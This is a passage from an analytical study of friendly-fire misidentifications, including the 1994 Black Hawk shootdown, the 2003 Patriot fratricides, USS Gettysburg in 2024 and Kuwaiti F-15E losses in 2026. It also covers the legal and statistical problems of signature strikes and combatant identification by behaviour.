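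### The visual pass

Visual identification, which American crews had returned to in Vietnam, is also a sensor test. It works only within a certain range and from certain angles, and it depends on the examples the observer has learned from.

The lead pilot passed the helicopters at more than 500 miles an hour, about 1,000 feet to one side and 300 feet above. He looked for three or four seconds while also avoiding mountains, talking on the radio and checking a book of silhouettes. The wingman looked for two or three seconds from farther away.

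The Black Hawks had external fuel tanks that resembled the weapon-carrying wings of a Hind. Their camouflage was green, whereas Iraqi Hinds were light brown and tan, but the F-15 pilots' briefings had never covered Iraqi colours. Helicopters made up 5 per cent of the slides in the pilots' last recognition training. The Army had taken the training photographs from the ground, and no picture of a Black Hawk showed the tanks. Each Black Hawk carried six American flags. Leveson reports that when the accident board had F-15s fly past Black Hawks under similar conditions, the test pilots could neither identify the helicopters nor see any of the flags.

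How much such a look proves also depends on the base rate. An officer who ran weekly meetings for the squadrons said he had repeatedly warned them that any helicopter they found on radar was probably American, Turkish or from the United Nations. Suppose that one unidentified helicopter in 20 was an Iraqi Hind and the rest were Black Hawks with tanks. Suppose also that a fast pass made 95 per cent of Hinds and 60 per cent of Black Hawks look like Hinds. The chance that a "Hind" was really a Hind would be:

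(0.05 × 0.95) ÷ (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.60) = about 8 per cent

If a slower, closer pass made only 1 per cent of Black Hawks look like Hinds, the chance that an apparent Hind really was one would rise to 83 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why a second pass could have been far more useful than the first. The lead pilot acknowledged to GAO that even a correctly recognised Hind could have been Syrian or Iranian rather than Iraqi.

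The wingman's visual check did little to verify the identification. The lead pilot reported two Hinds and asked the wingman to confirm. The wingman answered "Tally two", which the lead pilot took as agreement. The wingman later said he had meant only that he saw two helicopters. He told investigators that he had expected Hinds because of the lead pilot's call and had seen nothing to contradict it.

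### The rules of engagement

The rules of engagement were meant to slow pilots down so that others could check their judgement. The text of the rules remains secret, but according to Leveson they required pilots to consider whether an aircraft was lost, in distress, on a medical mission or carrying defectors. A separate written order required pilots to report any intercept of an unidentified aircraft to the Airborne Command Element, an officer aboard the AWACS who represented the air commander and had the authority to stop an attack.

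The F-15 pilots told the controllers about their contacts but did not consult this officer. He overheard them but did not intervene because he expected them to ask before firing. He later testified that he had taken the word "engaged" to mean they were going down for a closer look. The pilots fired about seven minutes after first detecting the helicopters.

The pilots had no need to hurry. The helicopters posed no threat to the fighters and were flying away from the area set aside for Kurdish refugees. The mission director told GAO that the F-15s could have returned to Turkish airspace, refuelled and still caught them before they left the no-fly zone. The last safeguard was meant to check the pilots' confidence, but it ended up depending on that confidence because they skipped the call.

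### Why the signs seemed to mean "Iraqi"

When the pilots fired, they had three reasons to think the helicopters were Iraqi: they were not on the schedule, did not give the expected reply and looked like Hinds. None of these features defines an Iraqi helicopter. The first two indicated an enemy only if every friendly aircraft was on the schedule and replying correctly, which would have been true in the system the pilots' orders described.

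The signs were also not independent. Poor coordination between the Army and the Air Force kept the helicopters off the pilots' timeline and left the helicopters with the wrong code. The mountains hid them from the AWACS, may have interrupted their Mode 4 replies and made a careful visual pass difficult. Once the pilots had ruled out friendly helicopters, "Iraqi" was the obvious remaining answer, and the fuel tanks looked like weapons. The tests mostly measured whether an aircraft was part of the Air Force's daily routine, and the Army's helicopters were not.

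### Practical drift

Snook calls the process that produced this separation "practical drift", which he defines as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". His theory has four stages, defined by whether people follow common rules or the needs of their own task, and by how closely the units depend on one another at the time.

1. Designed: planners write rules for the most demanding case, in which every unit depends on what the others do. In northern Iraq, every aircraft was to appear on a common schedule, change codes and radio frequency at the border, and come under the controller responsible for the zone.
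2. Engineered: the organisation begins to operate by these rules, but on most days the units hardly affect one another. The rules start to look like wasted effort.
3. Applied: each unit adopts whatever works for its own task. Nothing goes wrong, so the new habits seem safe, and newcomers learn them as the normal way to work.
4. Failed: an unusual situation makes the units depend on one another again. Each follows its local habits while assuming that the others still follow the written rules.

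How the AWACS crew handled helicopters shows the third stage most clearly. Controllers were supposed to hand aircraft over to a colleague when the aircraft entered the zone. The Black Hawks usually went only as far as Zakhu, so two handovers within a few minutes seemed pointless, and the first controller kept control of the helicopters. In *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, Leveson, Allen and Storey describe this as an efficient habit that appeared safe until the helicopters stayed longer and flew deeper into the zone. The controller responsible for the zone had never spoken to the helicopter crews.

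Other safeguards weakened in a similar way. Controllers knew that the Army helicopters had been sending the wrong code for months and did not correct it. Nobody from the helicopter unit had attended the Air Force's weekly scheduling meetings since December 1993. The last staff officer who actively coordinated the two services' flights left in January 1994. Briefings simplified the rules of engagement. None of these changes would have looked like a serious violation to the people making them, and the operation had flown more than 50,000 hours without a major accident.

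On 14 April the F-15 pilots relied on the written rule that nobody entered the no-fly zone before them, while the Black Hawk pilots relied on the AWACS crew to track them along their route. Each group expected the others to follow a procedure that had lapsed or no longer applied.

Drift, in which crews slowly abandon a rule, does not fit all the evidence equally well, because some of the problems came from decisions that managers made and failed to communicate. Someone on the air staff deliberately introduced the second Mode 1 code, and the Army never received the change. The exemption for flights to Zakhu was also official, and the helicopters' use of the wrong radio frequency seems to have been official too. Joan Piper, the mother of one of the dead, attended the hearings and reported the commander's testimony that his staff had presented the use of that frequency to him as a safety measure,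 because the helicopters lacked the F-15s' jam-resistant radios.

### Negligence and command failure

An Air Force task force of more than 120 people blamed individual failures by the AWACS crew, who had not given the pilots an accurate picture, and by the pilots, who had misidentified their target. GAO found further evidence about the pilots' conduct. About a week before the shootdown, other F-15 pilots had at first ignored the Airborne Command Element's orders to break off an intercept. The director of air operations had then told the F-15 unit's representative that this officer had the final word.

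Officials also described an intense rivalry between the F-15 pilots and F-16 pilots, who had made the operation's only previous fighter shootdown. Two F-16s were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes after the F-15s. The operation's commander thought this partly explained the F-15 pilots' haste, since consulting anyone would have slowed the attack and lost them their chance at a shootdown. The motive is plausible, but he was inferring what the pilots were thinking, and his own command was also under investigation.

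The accident board put more weight on command. The chain of events it described began with the task force's failure to give its components clear guidance and ended with the misidentification. The legal proceedings did not settle who was responsible. The Air Force dropped charges of negligent homicide and dereliction of duty against the wingman. It court-martialled only the AWACS senior director, for dereliction of duty, and the court acquitted him.

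### Leveson's analysis

Leveson treats accidents as failures of control, in which an organisation does not maintain the conditions it needs, such as fighter pilots knowing where every friendly aircraft is. For each level, from the aircraft up to the generals, she asks how it was supposed to maintain those conditions, what information it had and why it failed. She explains much of the Black Hawk case by "asynchronous evolution", in which one part of a system changes and the parts that depend on it do not. The concept covers changes in crews' habits as well as official decisions, so it accounts for the second code and the exemption better than drift does.

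Leveson also disputes some of Snook's details. He attributed the missing handover partly to a broken console, which had forced one controller to sit away from his colleague. Leveson replies that controllers normally didn't hand over helicopters even when they sat side by side. Snook also pointed out that the crew had never trained together, but she notes that experienced controllers and instructors were just as confused about who was responsible for helicopters. She does not accept that a habit of short radio calls explains why nobody corrected the codes, since the crews had months to raise the matter on the ground.

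Her objections are convincing, but they weaken Snook's account of particular failures more than his general theory. The practice of keeping the helicopters under the first controller is itself a good example of drift. Her method has a different weakness. An analyst using it looks for inadequate control at every level and will probably find some in almost any large organisation, including those that have had no accident. The method is better for listing repairs than for showing which failures caused the accident.

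### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Since all of these accounts draw on the same few minutes, the most useful evidence would come from other flights.

| Explanation | What earlier flights should show | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Individual negligence | Other F-15 crews in the same position consulted the command officer or looked again | The officer said fighters normally asked him; a legal adviser to the board said this "may not have been common practice" |
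| Practical drift | Many crews had gradually stopped following the same rules, without noticing the danger | True of helicopter handovers; unclear for reports to the command officer |
| Command failure | Warnings reached senior officers, who did not act | Helicopter pilots said they had complained in October 1993 about fighters locking radar on to them; new radios came only after the shootdown |
| Asynchronous evolution | Errors began soon after one unit changed and another did not | True of the second Mode 1 code |

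The radar lock-ons in 1993 could be especially informative. If fighter crews had repeatedly found Black Hawks that did not reply correctly and then identified them properly, investigators could compare those crews' actions with what happened on 14 April. Recordings showing that the 1993 crews routinely called the command officer or made slower passes would strengthen the case against the two pilots. If the crews had avoided the same mistake only because someone happened to recognise a helicopter in time, the case for drift would be stronger.

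The surviving testimony cannot replace such records. The pilots gave much of it while facing possible prosecution, and their accounts changed. The lead pilot had also forgotten to switch on his cockpit tape.

On the present evidence, drift and uncoordinated changes explain well why the system lost track of the helicopters, but they explain the speed of the attack less well. The pilots' superiors had restated the duty to consult the command officer only days before, and nothing about the helicopters required an immediate shot. But GAO thought it was hard to predict whether a direct call to the officer would have changed the outcome, and he wrongly believed that the Black Hawks had landed.

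After the shootdown, commanders put helicopter times on the daily schedule, required a successful Mode 4 check before any aircraft entered the zone, and had white stripes painted on the Black Hawks' rotor blades. An assessment team made more than 40 recommendations in 1994, and a second team made another 166 after visiting in October 1995. Both reports were classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether practice had begun to depart from procedure again.

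## Friendly jets taken for missiles by Patriot in 2003 and USS Gettysburg in 2024

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, days into the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing the pilot and navigator instantly. Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in this war. Its crew fired because the symbol on their radar screen marked the Tornado as a missile coming straight at them. The crew had to decide whether to believe a classification made by software, whereas on the *Vincennes* and over northern Iraq people had decided what the aircraft was.

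### Criteria drawn from missiles worldwide

An anti-radiation missile homes in on a radar's emissions, as Harpy does, and a Patriot battery cannot work without its radar. According to the Ministry of Defence's report on the shootdown, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot's computer identified such missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria were very broad because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, not just the known threat from Iraq.

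1. The Tornado, the second of a pair, began its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base, and its flight profile met the criteria.
2. The battery sent an IFF challenge and received no answer.
3. The crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile heading directly for them.
4. The rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire at such a missile in self-defence, and they did. The Tornado was just under 18,000 feet up when the Patriot missile struck.

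An RAF board of inquiry found that the crew had followed the rules, but it criticised the rules for giving too little protection to a misclassified friendly aircraft and thought the criteria should have been much tighter. A test that covers every model of missile has to accept a wide range of flight paths, and a jet coming in to land can fall within that range. Criteria limited to Iraq's known weapons would have protected more jets, at the risk of missing a missile Iraq had secretly acquired. That risk was probably worth taking, since coalition jets were flying home past the battery.

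With criteria this broad, a descending jet depended heavily on its transponder to avoid being classified as a missile. The inquiry concluded that an encrypted Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the shot. Mode 4 had worked when ground crew checked it before engine start, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any challenge during the mission. It thought the most likely cause was a power failure, possibly one that triggered no cockpit warning. The crew could follow the procedure for returning with a failed transponder only if they knew theirs had failed.

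The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. Perhaps for that reason, nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry listed the missing codes as a contributory factor. But if the Tornado's transponder had lost power, it could not have answered in Mode 1 either, so the codes may have made no difference. The poor link to headquarters seems more important. The inquiry thought that with a fuller picture of the airspace, the battery's crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a failed transponder.

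Waiting might also have saved the Tornado, as the inquiry thought the computer would probably have reclassified it when its flight path changed. But Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Accounts differ on how long they had to decide. The Ministry of Defence gives about one minute. The US Army later asked John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at its research laboratory, to study the human side of Patriot's mistakes. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the time at less than ten seconds.

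The head of RAF Strike Command, who reviewed the inquiry, wanted every aircraft to exchange an IFF challenge and reply with a control authority after take-off. He also wanted a cockpit warning for every way the Tornado's transponder could fail. These changes would help a crew discover a failed transponder in time, but they would not stop Patriot from classifying a jet that gave no IFF reply as a missile, because the classification criteria were in American software.

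### A false track and a real aircraft

After the Tornado shootdown, American commanders wanted targets checked again before any Patriot fired, so they kept the launchers on standby and left the rest of the system in automatic mode. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this safeguard failed in April, when a battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only when an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In April 2003, electromagnetic interference between radars produced a false track that the system classed as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired.

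The interceptor was a PAC-3, which destroys its target by hitting it and switches on its own radar seeker as it gets close. There was no ballistic missile, and the seeker locked on to the F/A-18. A second sensor can catch the first one's mistake, but the seeker had no way to report that the expected target was missing, so the false track led to the loss of the jet.

Hawley wrote in his earlier report that the system misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. He later wrote that nobody had classified the aircraft at all, and he doubted that the launch crew knew for certain what they had hit. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director, reasoning that there had been enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley considered this unfair and attributed it to hindsight.

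In another friendly-fire incident in the same war, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy surface-to-air missile system. If the pilot relied on the battery's radar emissions, Harpy's signal library allows the same kind of mistake.

### Four thousand friends for every enemy

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that gives the Pentagon independent advice, reviewed Patriot's record in the war. It counted 41,000 coalition flights, 60 Patriot fire units and nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles, and described this as a 4,000-to-1 ratio of friends to enemies. (Dividing 41,000 by nine gives nearly 4,600, so the Board's figure is a rough one.)

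With 4,000 friendly aircraft for every enemy missile, even a test far more accurate than the one in the earlier IFF calculation produces mostly false alarms. Suppose the software catches every missile but misclassifies 0.1 per cent of friendly aircraft as missiles, an illustrative rate not drawn from any measurement of Patriot. It would flag four friendly aircraft for each missile, so only one alarm in five would be real. For there to be only one false alarm per 100 real missiles, the error rate would have to fall to one in 400,000.

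Patriot did much better than a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, which would have meant 41 false alarms in the 41,000 flights. It shot down two friendly aircraft, about one for every 20,000 flights. But American batteries made only 11 engagements in the whole war, so those two mistakes were 18 per cent of the total, a rate that Hawley calls unacceptable. The rate per flight also leaves out how often each aircraft came within view of a battery. The Board thought the 60 fire units could have made millions of such observations, so even a very unlikely failure had many chances to occur.

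Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal an error this rare. To be 95 per cent confident that a system makes fewer than one mistake in 20,000 passes, testers would need about 60,000 passes without a mistake, more than all the coalition's flights in the war. They could learn more from fewer flights by deliberately testing hard cases, such as jets descending towards the radar without working transponders.

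Patriot did well against the missiles it was there to stop. Its batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, and none of the nine caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The Board judged the missile defence a "substantial success", but acknowledged that these missiles were relatively slow and, unlike the Scuds of 1991, did not break up in flight.

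Both the success and the shootdowns resulted from what the Board described as Patriot's largely automatic operation. This design suited heavy missile attacks, in which hesitation is dangerous and most objects on the screen are enemies. But Iraq launched few missiles, and most of what Patriot's radars could detect in the air was friendly. The Board also found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the money and determination to fix it. Air-defence systems shared so little information that a battery could be "very much alone".

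### Why crews trusted the software

Hawley had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. An engineer at the main contractor told him that the company had adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's users expected to need it only in a nuclear war, when they would accept almost any risk of error. Patriot operates much lower, where there are many more aircraft and the software is more likely to misidentify them. Hawley calls its firing logic "brittle", meaning it cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations.

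When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army advised crews not to use the automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for a person to direct each step of an engagement, so crews switched it on against Iraqi Scuds in 1991. Anecdotal reports described close calls with friendly aircraft, but the Army came out of the war with great confidence in the system, and then reduced its crews' training and experience. In 1992, Hawley wrote a paper warning of the dangers of relying on automation in air defence. After the 2003 shootdowns, a warrant officer on the investigating team told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot".

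Operational tests had also shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft. According to Hawley's 2007 report, developers did not fully correct the fault, and the crews' training and procedures did not cover it. The Army assumed operators would make up for the software's errors, but nobody tested whether they could. The general who commissioned Hawley's study described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Crews practised fixed drills, often with inexperienced people in the most important positions, in a culture of "trusting the system without question".

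Hawley's diagnosis deserves weight because he made it 11 years before the shootdowns. It explains the F/A-18 shootdown well, since whoever gave the order that led to the launch did not know or had forgotten what the automatic mode would do. It explains the Tornado shootdown less fully, because even a more sceptical crew would have had seconds to decide, or a minute at most, with no Mode 1 codes and a poor link to headquarters. They would have had little to check the computer's label against, and waiting would have been dangerous if the label was right.

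### Putting people back in control

Hawley's team recommended giving soldiers the final decision on firing and making crews much more expert. The Defense Science Board wanted more operator control too, supported by new software, displays and training. It also called for repairs to Mode 4 and safe corridors for returning aircraft. The Army no longer thought two people in a van were enough to make these decisions, so it tried out a new fire coordination centre for each battalion, similar in concept to the room from which an Aegis cruiser fights.

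In a 2006 test of the new centre and improved software, Hawley found that mistaken shootdowns, and the conditions that lead to them, were "still all-too-frequent". By 2017 the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong and was teaching crews how to question a classification. But training was not substantially longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. Similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

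By then Hawley had also become less hopeful about human supervision. He wrote that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, and that he was no longer sure what adequate training would mean. People are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right, so he called expecting them to catch its rare mistakes "an unreasonable performance expectation". This is a serious problem for the Board's main recommendation, which depends on operators catching those mistakes. Hawley still supports automation against a mass missile attack, which could overwhelm people who had to approve every shot.

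Taking the decision to fire away from the battery also carries a risk. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot from firing, even in self-defence, unless an Air Force controller approved the shot. A ballistic missile often arrives before a controller can do so. Hawley notes that the rule in effect took Patriot out of the war, and that by luck Iraq launched no more missiles for it to stop.

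A commander could in principle switch modes to suit the traffic, using automatic mode during a missile barrage and requiring approval when most aircraft overhead are friendly. But the Board expected missiles and aircraft to appear at the same time in future wars, and then neither mode would be right for everything on the screen.

### USS Gettysburg

The Red Sea had that mixture in December 2024. The Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement that controls much of Yemen, had attacked US Navy forces there more than 200 times since October 2023. On 21 December the strike group of the carrier USS *Harry S. Truman* launched its first attack on Houthi targets, and the Houthis responded sooner than expected with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles.

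Early the next morning, local time, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired at two F/A-18 Super Hornets coming in to land on the carrier. The *Gettysburg*, which was in charge of the strike group's air defence, had identified the first jet as a Houthi cruise missile. The jet's two crew members watched the ship's missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. The second jet's crew accelerated and waited, and another missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. Nobody was seriously injured.

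The Navy released its investigation in December 2025, with many passages blacked out. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* and Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) both quote it at length. Two systems should have shown that the jets were friendly:

- The ship's IFF equipment had been failing intermittently and in several different ways. Sometimes it displayed out-of-date replies or no Mode 5 replies at all, and sometimes it failed to match replies with the tracks that ships in the group shared.
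- Link 16, a data network through which aircraft automatically send their position and identity, had worked poorly for weeks. On the evening of the attack it was down from about six o'clock until just after nine.

The Tornado's fault stopped the replies of one aircraft, but a fault in a ship's own equipment can hide the replies of every friendly aircraft around it. A missing reply then does nothing to distinguish friends from enemies. Operators can allow for this only if they know about the fault. According to TWZ, those on duty aboard the Gettysburg did not know that the IFF system was not working. Investigators wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that both systems were working.

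Air Force Times reports that observers on the ship also mistakenly thought all the friendly aircraft had landed, and that the two jets were labeled "unknown" instead of "friendly". A crew that believes no friendly aircraft are in the air is likely to take an unknown contact for an enemy, even if the other evidence is weak. The F-15 pilots over Iraq in 1994 had reasoned in much the same way from a schedule that showed no helicopters.

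Several circumstances made it harder to correct the mistake. The ship had reduced its main radar's coverage while its helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before firing. The radar aircraft overhead was also having radar trouble. The *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group and had taken no part in planning the attack on Yemen. The carrier's aviators had prepared an air-defence briefing, but it did not reach every unit involved.

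Aegis worked as designed on the *Vincennes*, and Ding blamed the design, but on the *Gettysburg* parts of the system were not working as intended. A Navy official told reporters that the IFF software problem existed "across the board", not just on cruisers. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million to correct Aegis faults and has started 15 training initiatives.

### The captain's decision

Captain Justin Hodges, who commanded the *Gettysburg*, had some evidence that friendly jets might still be flying. He knew that his superiors had reassigned strike aircraft to defend the ships against drones and missiles. The change surprised him, and he had called them to raise his concern. Aircraft returning to a carrier fly towards it, as an anti-ship missile would, so their direction did little to distinguish them from missiles. Speed should have been more informative, since a jet slows down to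 land.

Other warnings came from outside the ship. A legal officer on the strike group's staff noticed that a track others had identified as a missile had the marks of a friendly aircraft. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us". According to TWZ, the ship's crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire and were unsure what they were shooting at.

The battle watch captain could have ordered the shooting to stop, but did not do so for almost five minutes after the first report. That delay explains only part of what happened, because both missiles had left the ship within about a minute. But the *Gettysburg* had also targeted a third Super Hornet, and nobody ordered it not to fire during the delay. Task & Purpose also reports a finding that the admiral commanding the strike group should have prevented the shot at the second jet.

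The investigators blamed Hodges most. They concluded that the decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to him, and called it "neither responsible nor prudent". Fogarty had reached the opposite verdict on Captain Rogers of the *Vincennes*. The two inquiries seem to have used different standards. Fogarty judged Rogers by what his crew had told him, even though much of it was false. The *Gettysburg* investigators also considered what Hodges could have found out, including the condition of his equipment and the weakness of his team.

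The stricter standard gives captains a reason to find out which sensors are failing before they need them. The standard is harder to justify if subordinates do not report the faults, and TWZ notes that information about the failures had not been passed properly up the chain of command. The investigators accepted that some decisions that constrained Hodges were beyond his control, and that action at several levels could have prevented the shot. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that they also faulted crew members of all ranks for missing warning signs and relying too much on the ship's technology.

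The Navy's short account, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the incident to too little joint training, a lack of cohesion in the strike group and a failure by the cruiser's crew to back one another up. It does not mention IFF or Link 16, so someone who read only that account would see the incident as a human failure and miss the part the broken signals played.

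Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted some of the blame in writing, saying he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk accumulated" in the strike group from the state of its equipment and its level of skill. Hodges left the ship in January 2025. Air Force Times describes him as relieved of his post, but *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, on the naval blog Station HYPO, says he left through a change of command and was not fired. The Navy has kept any disciplinary measures secret.

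### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

Much less is public about the three American F-15Es that Kuwaiti forces shot down on 2 March 2026. *US F-15Es shot down by Kuwaiti ‘friendly fire', crews eject* (Jennings, 2026) says that Kuwait's defence ministry reported the losses first. CENTCOM then announced that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot the jets down by mistake and that Kuwait had acknowledged it. Any Iranian claim to have destroyed them would therefore contradict both governments' accounts.

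CENTCOM did not identify the weapon. The next day, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing three people familiar with initial reports, that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles and hit all three jets. Rogoway (2026), writing for TWZ, could not confirm this but found it plausible. One F-15E came down with its engines burning and its tail fins missing, and all six crew members survived, which suggested small missiles fired from behind. If the missiles were heat-seeking, the American crews might have had no warning until the first one exploded. The press account does not conflict with the official one, because "air defenses" could cover a fighter as well as a ground battery.

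By May the unconfirmed version had begun to appear as fact. Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) states that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 shot down the three jets. The October update of the list behind that tally, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), more cautiously attributes the losses to friendly fire over Kuwait and cites only CENTCOM's statement of 2 March. Three of the four F-15Es it lists as destroyed in the war are the ones lost over Kuwait.

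If one pilot did shoot down all three, the losses probably stemmed from a single error. A pilot who has decided that the first aircraft in a group is hostile will tend to assume the same of the others, under the informal rule of guilt by association. A mistake was also more likely because Kuwaiti pilots had good reason to expect an enemy. Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace at the time, and one hit a base and killed six Americans. But a drone and an F-15E differ greatly in size and speed, so the drones alone do not explain why a pilot would fire at three large fighters.

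Conditions were similar on 4 December, when one American aircraft brought down another, the F-16 whose loss led the Pentagon to change its wording. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, reports that the pilot ejected after Iran launched several drones and missiles at ships and American forces nearby. A full investigation is under way.

CENTCOM announced nine months ago that it was investigating the cause of the Kuwaiti shootdown, but no findings appear to be public. It is therefore still unknown whether the F-15Es' transponders were replying, whether the Kuwaiti forces could read the replies, and whether anyone had told them that American jets would be there.

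## Identifying combatants by behaviour and data

An F-15E is a friendly aircraft whether or not its transponder works. In wars against armed groups, however, a person's legal status depends on what that person does and can change within hours.

### Function and conduct in the law

In a war between states, an army may attack any member of the enemy's armed forces, including the cooks, but not medics, chaplains, or soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Official records establish membership, and uniforms display it. Insurgents seldom have either, so lawyers need another basis for deciding who belongs to their forces. Melzer (2009), in *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*, gives the ICRC's answer, under which an army may directly attack:

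- members of an organised armed group who have a "continuous combat function", a lasting role in preparing, carrying out or commanding its attacks, for as long as they hold that role
- civilians who take a direct part in hostilities, but only during the particular act, including preparations for it and the journey there and back.

An act counts as direct participation only if it is likely to cause military harm or harm protected people or objects, would cause that harm directly, and is meant to help one side against the other. An armed group's recruiters, financiers and propagandists normally remain civilians, as do people who make or smuggle its weapons outside specific operations.

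Suppose three men are hoeing a field at noon. One of them, who belongs to no group, planted a roadside bomb at dawn and walked home. Another works full-time in a bomb-laying team, and the third collects money for it. On Melzer's reading, soldiers could have attacked the first man until he got home, but now they can only arrest him. They may attack the second man at any time, but they may not attack the third. Footage from an overhead camera would show only three men with hoes, which isn't enough to determine which of them may be attacked.

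Melzer calls the first man's loss and recovery of protection a "revolving door" and defends it because even repeated participation does not reliably predict what a civilian will do next. The guidance is not binding, and some states read the law differently. *Totality of the Circumstances* (Krebsbach, 2017) contrasts the guidance with the US Department of Defense's Law of War Manual, which rejects the revolving door for people who take part repeatedly. Israel's High Court held in 2006 that a civilian who joins a terrorist organisation and commits a chain of attacks may still be attacked during the short rests between them. Lawyers could therefore agree on every fact about a person and still disagree about that person's status.

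The presumption of civilian status applies here too. According to Melzer, how much doubt is tolerable depends on the available intelligence, the urgency and the harm a mistake would do. Experts whom the ICRC consulted noted that troops responding to an attack can usually judge people only by their conduct, whereas planners of an operation can use solid intelligence about someone's role.

### Signature strikes

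American drone crews have carried out planned attacks, called signature strikes, on men whose names they did not know, solely because the men's behaviour resembled that of militants. The CIA reportedly began using such strikes in Pakistan in 2008. Analysts watched drone video, sometimes for days, and used patterns such as armed men gathering or trucks visiting a suspected camp as a proxy for membership of an armed group.

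Some patterns are much better evidence than others. The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller reviewed signatures that journalists had reported by 2013 and considered some legally adequate, such as handling explosives, and others inadequate, such as being a man of military age in an area of known terrorist activity. Someone planting a bomb is taking a direct part in hostilities, so that behaviour comes close to defining the category. Being a man of military age in a particular area is weak evidence because most of the farmers there also fit that description.

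Article 36 argues that a detected firearm would not be enough to make someone a lawful target, even when combined with the person's clothing, gestures, height and location. Suppose a district has 200 militants and 20,000 other men, and that in a given month half of the militants and 2 per cent of the others travel in an armed group. That makes 100 militants and 400 other men, so a strike on a randomly chosen armed traveller would hit a militant one time in five. Article 36 also notes that people intervened before and during every one of these strikes, so automation was not the source of the problem.

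On 17 March 2011, missiles killed about 40 people at an open-air meeting in Datta Khel, in north-western Pakistan. Pakistani officials and survivors described it as a tribal council about a dispute over a chromite mine, with a few Taliban members present. American officials, speaking anonymously, maintained that the dead were militants. A tribal council that includes some Taliban may look much like a Taliban meeting from above.

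### Counting the dead

In May 2012 several officials told the New York Times that the Obama administration's method of counting deaths from strikes in effect treated all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence gathered afterwards proved them innocent. The White House replied in a May 2013 fact sheet that men of military age may be non-combatants, and that the government did not deem all such men near a target to be combatants. The two accounts do not quite contradict each other, because the government denied applying a rule without exceptions, whereas the officials had described a default that evidence could overturn.

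In 2016 the Director of National Intelligence reported that 473 strikes outside the main war zones between 2009 and 2015 had killed between 2,372 and 2,581 combatants and between 64 and 116 non-combatants. Independent groups' estimates of non-combatant deaths ranged from just over 200 to about 900. The government attributed the difference partly to intelligence that outsiders lacked and partly to militants' propaganda. Either explanation could be true.

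The default matters because it relies on the same proxy as the weaker signatures. The table compares two invented campaigns that each kill 500 people. In both, staff record every dead man as a combatant because they receive no later evidence.

| | Accurate signature | Poor signature |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters killed | 380 | 60 |
| Civilian men killed | 40 | 360 |
| Women and children killed | 80 | 80 |
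| Recorded as combatants | 420 | 420 |
| Recorded as civilians | 80 | 80 |

Civilians make up 24 per cent of the dead in one campaign and 88 per cent in the other, but the records show 16 per cent for both. An officer who used those records to compare the signatures would have no reason to drop the worse one. More records of the same kind would not help. The officer needs evidence that does not depend on age, sex or location, such as the names and occupations of the dead.

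An auditor can confirm that staff took every required step in targeting without learning whether the people they hit were fighters. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2021) found that CENTCOM and its subordinate commands had followed doctrine when they chose and struck targets, but had applied the requirements for handling civilian casualties inconsistently.

### Kabul, 29 August 2021

On 26 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a suicide bomber from the local branch of Islamic State killed 13 American service members and at least 170 other people at Kabul airport. Three days later, drones followed a white Toyota Corolla around the city for eight hours. One of them destroyed the car with a missile in the courtyard of a house, killing three men and seven children.

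The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was an electrical engineer who had worked since 2006 for Nutrition and Education International, an American aid group. Officials did not know who he was when they fired. They justified the strike as self-defence against an imminent attack, not as a signature strike, but they had selected the car on the same kind of evidence.

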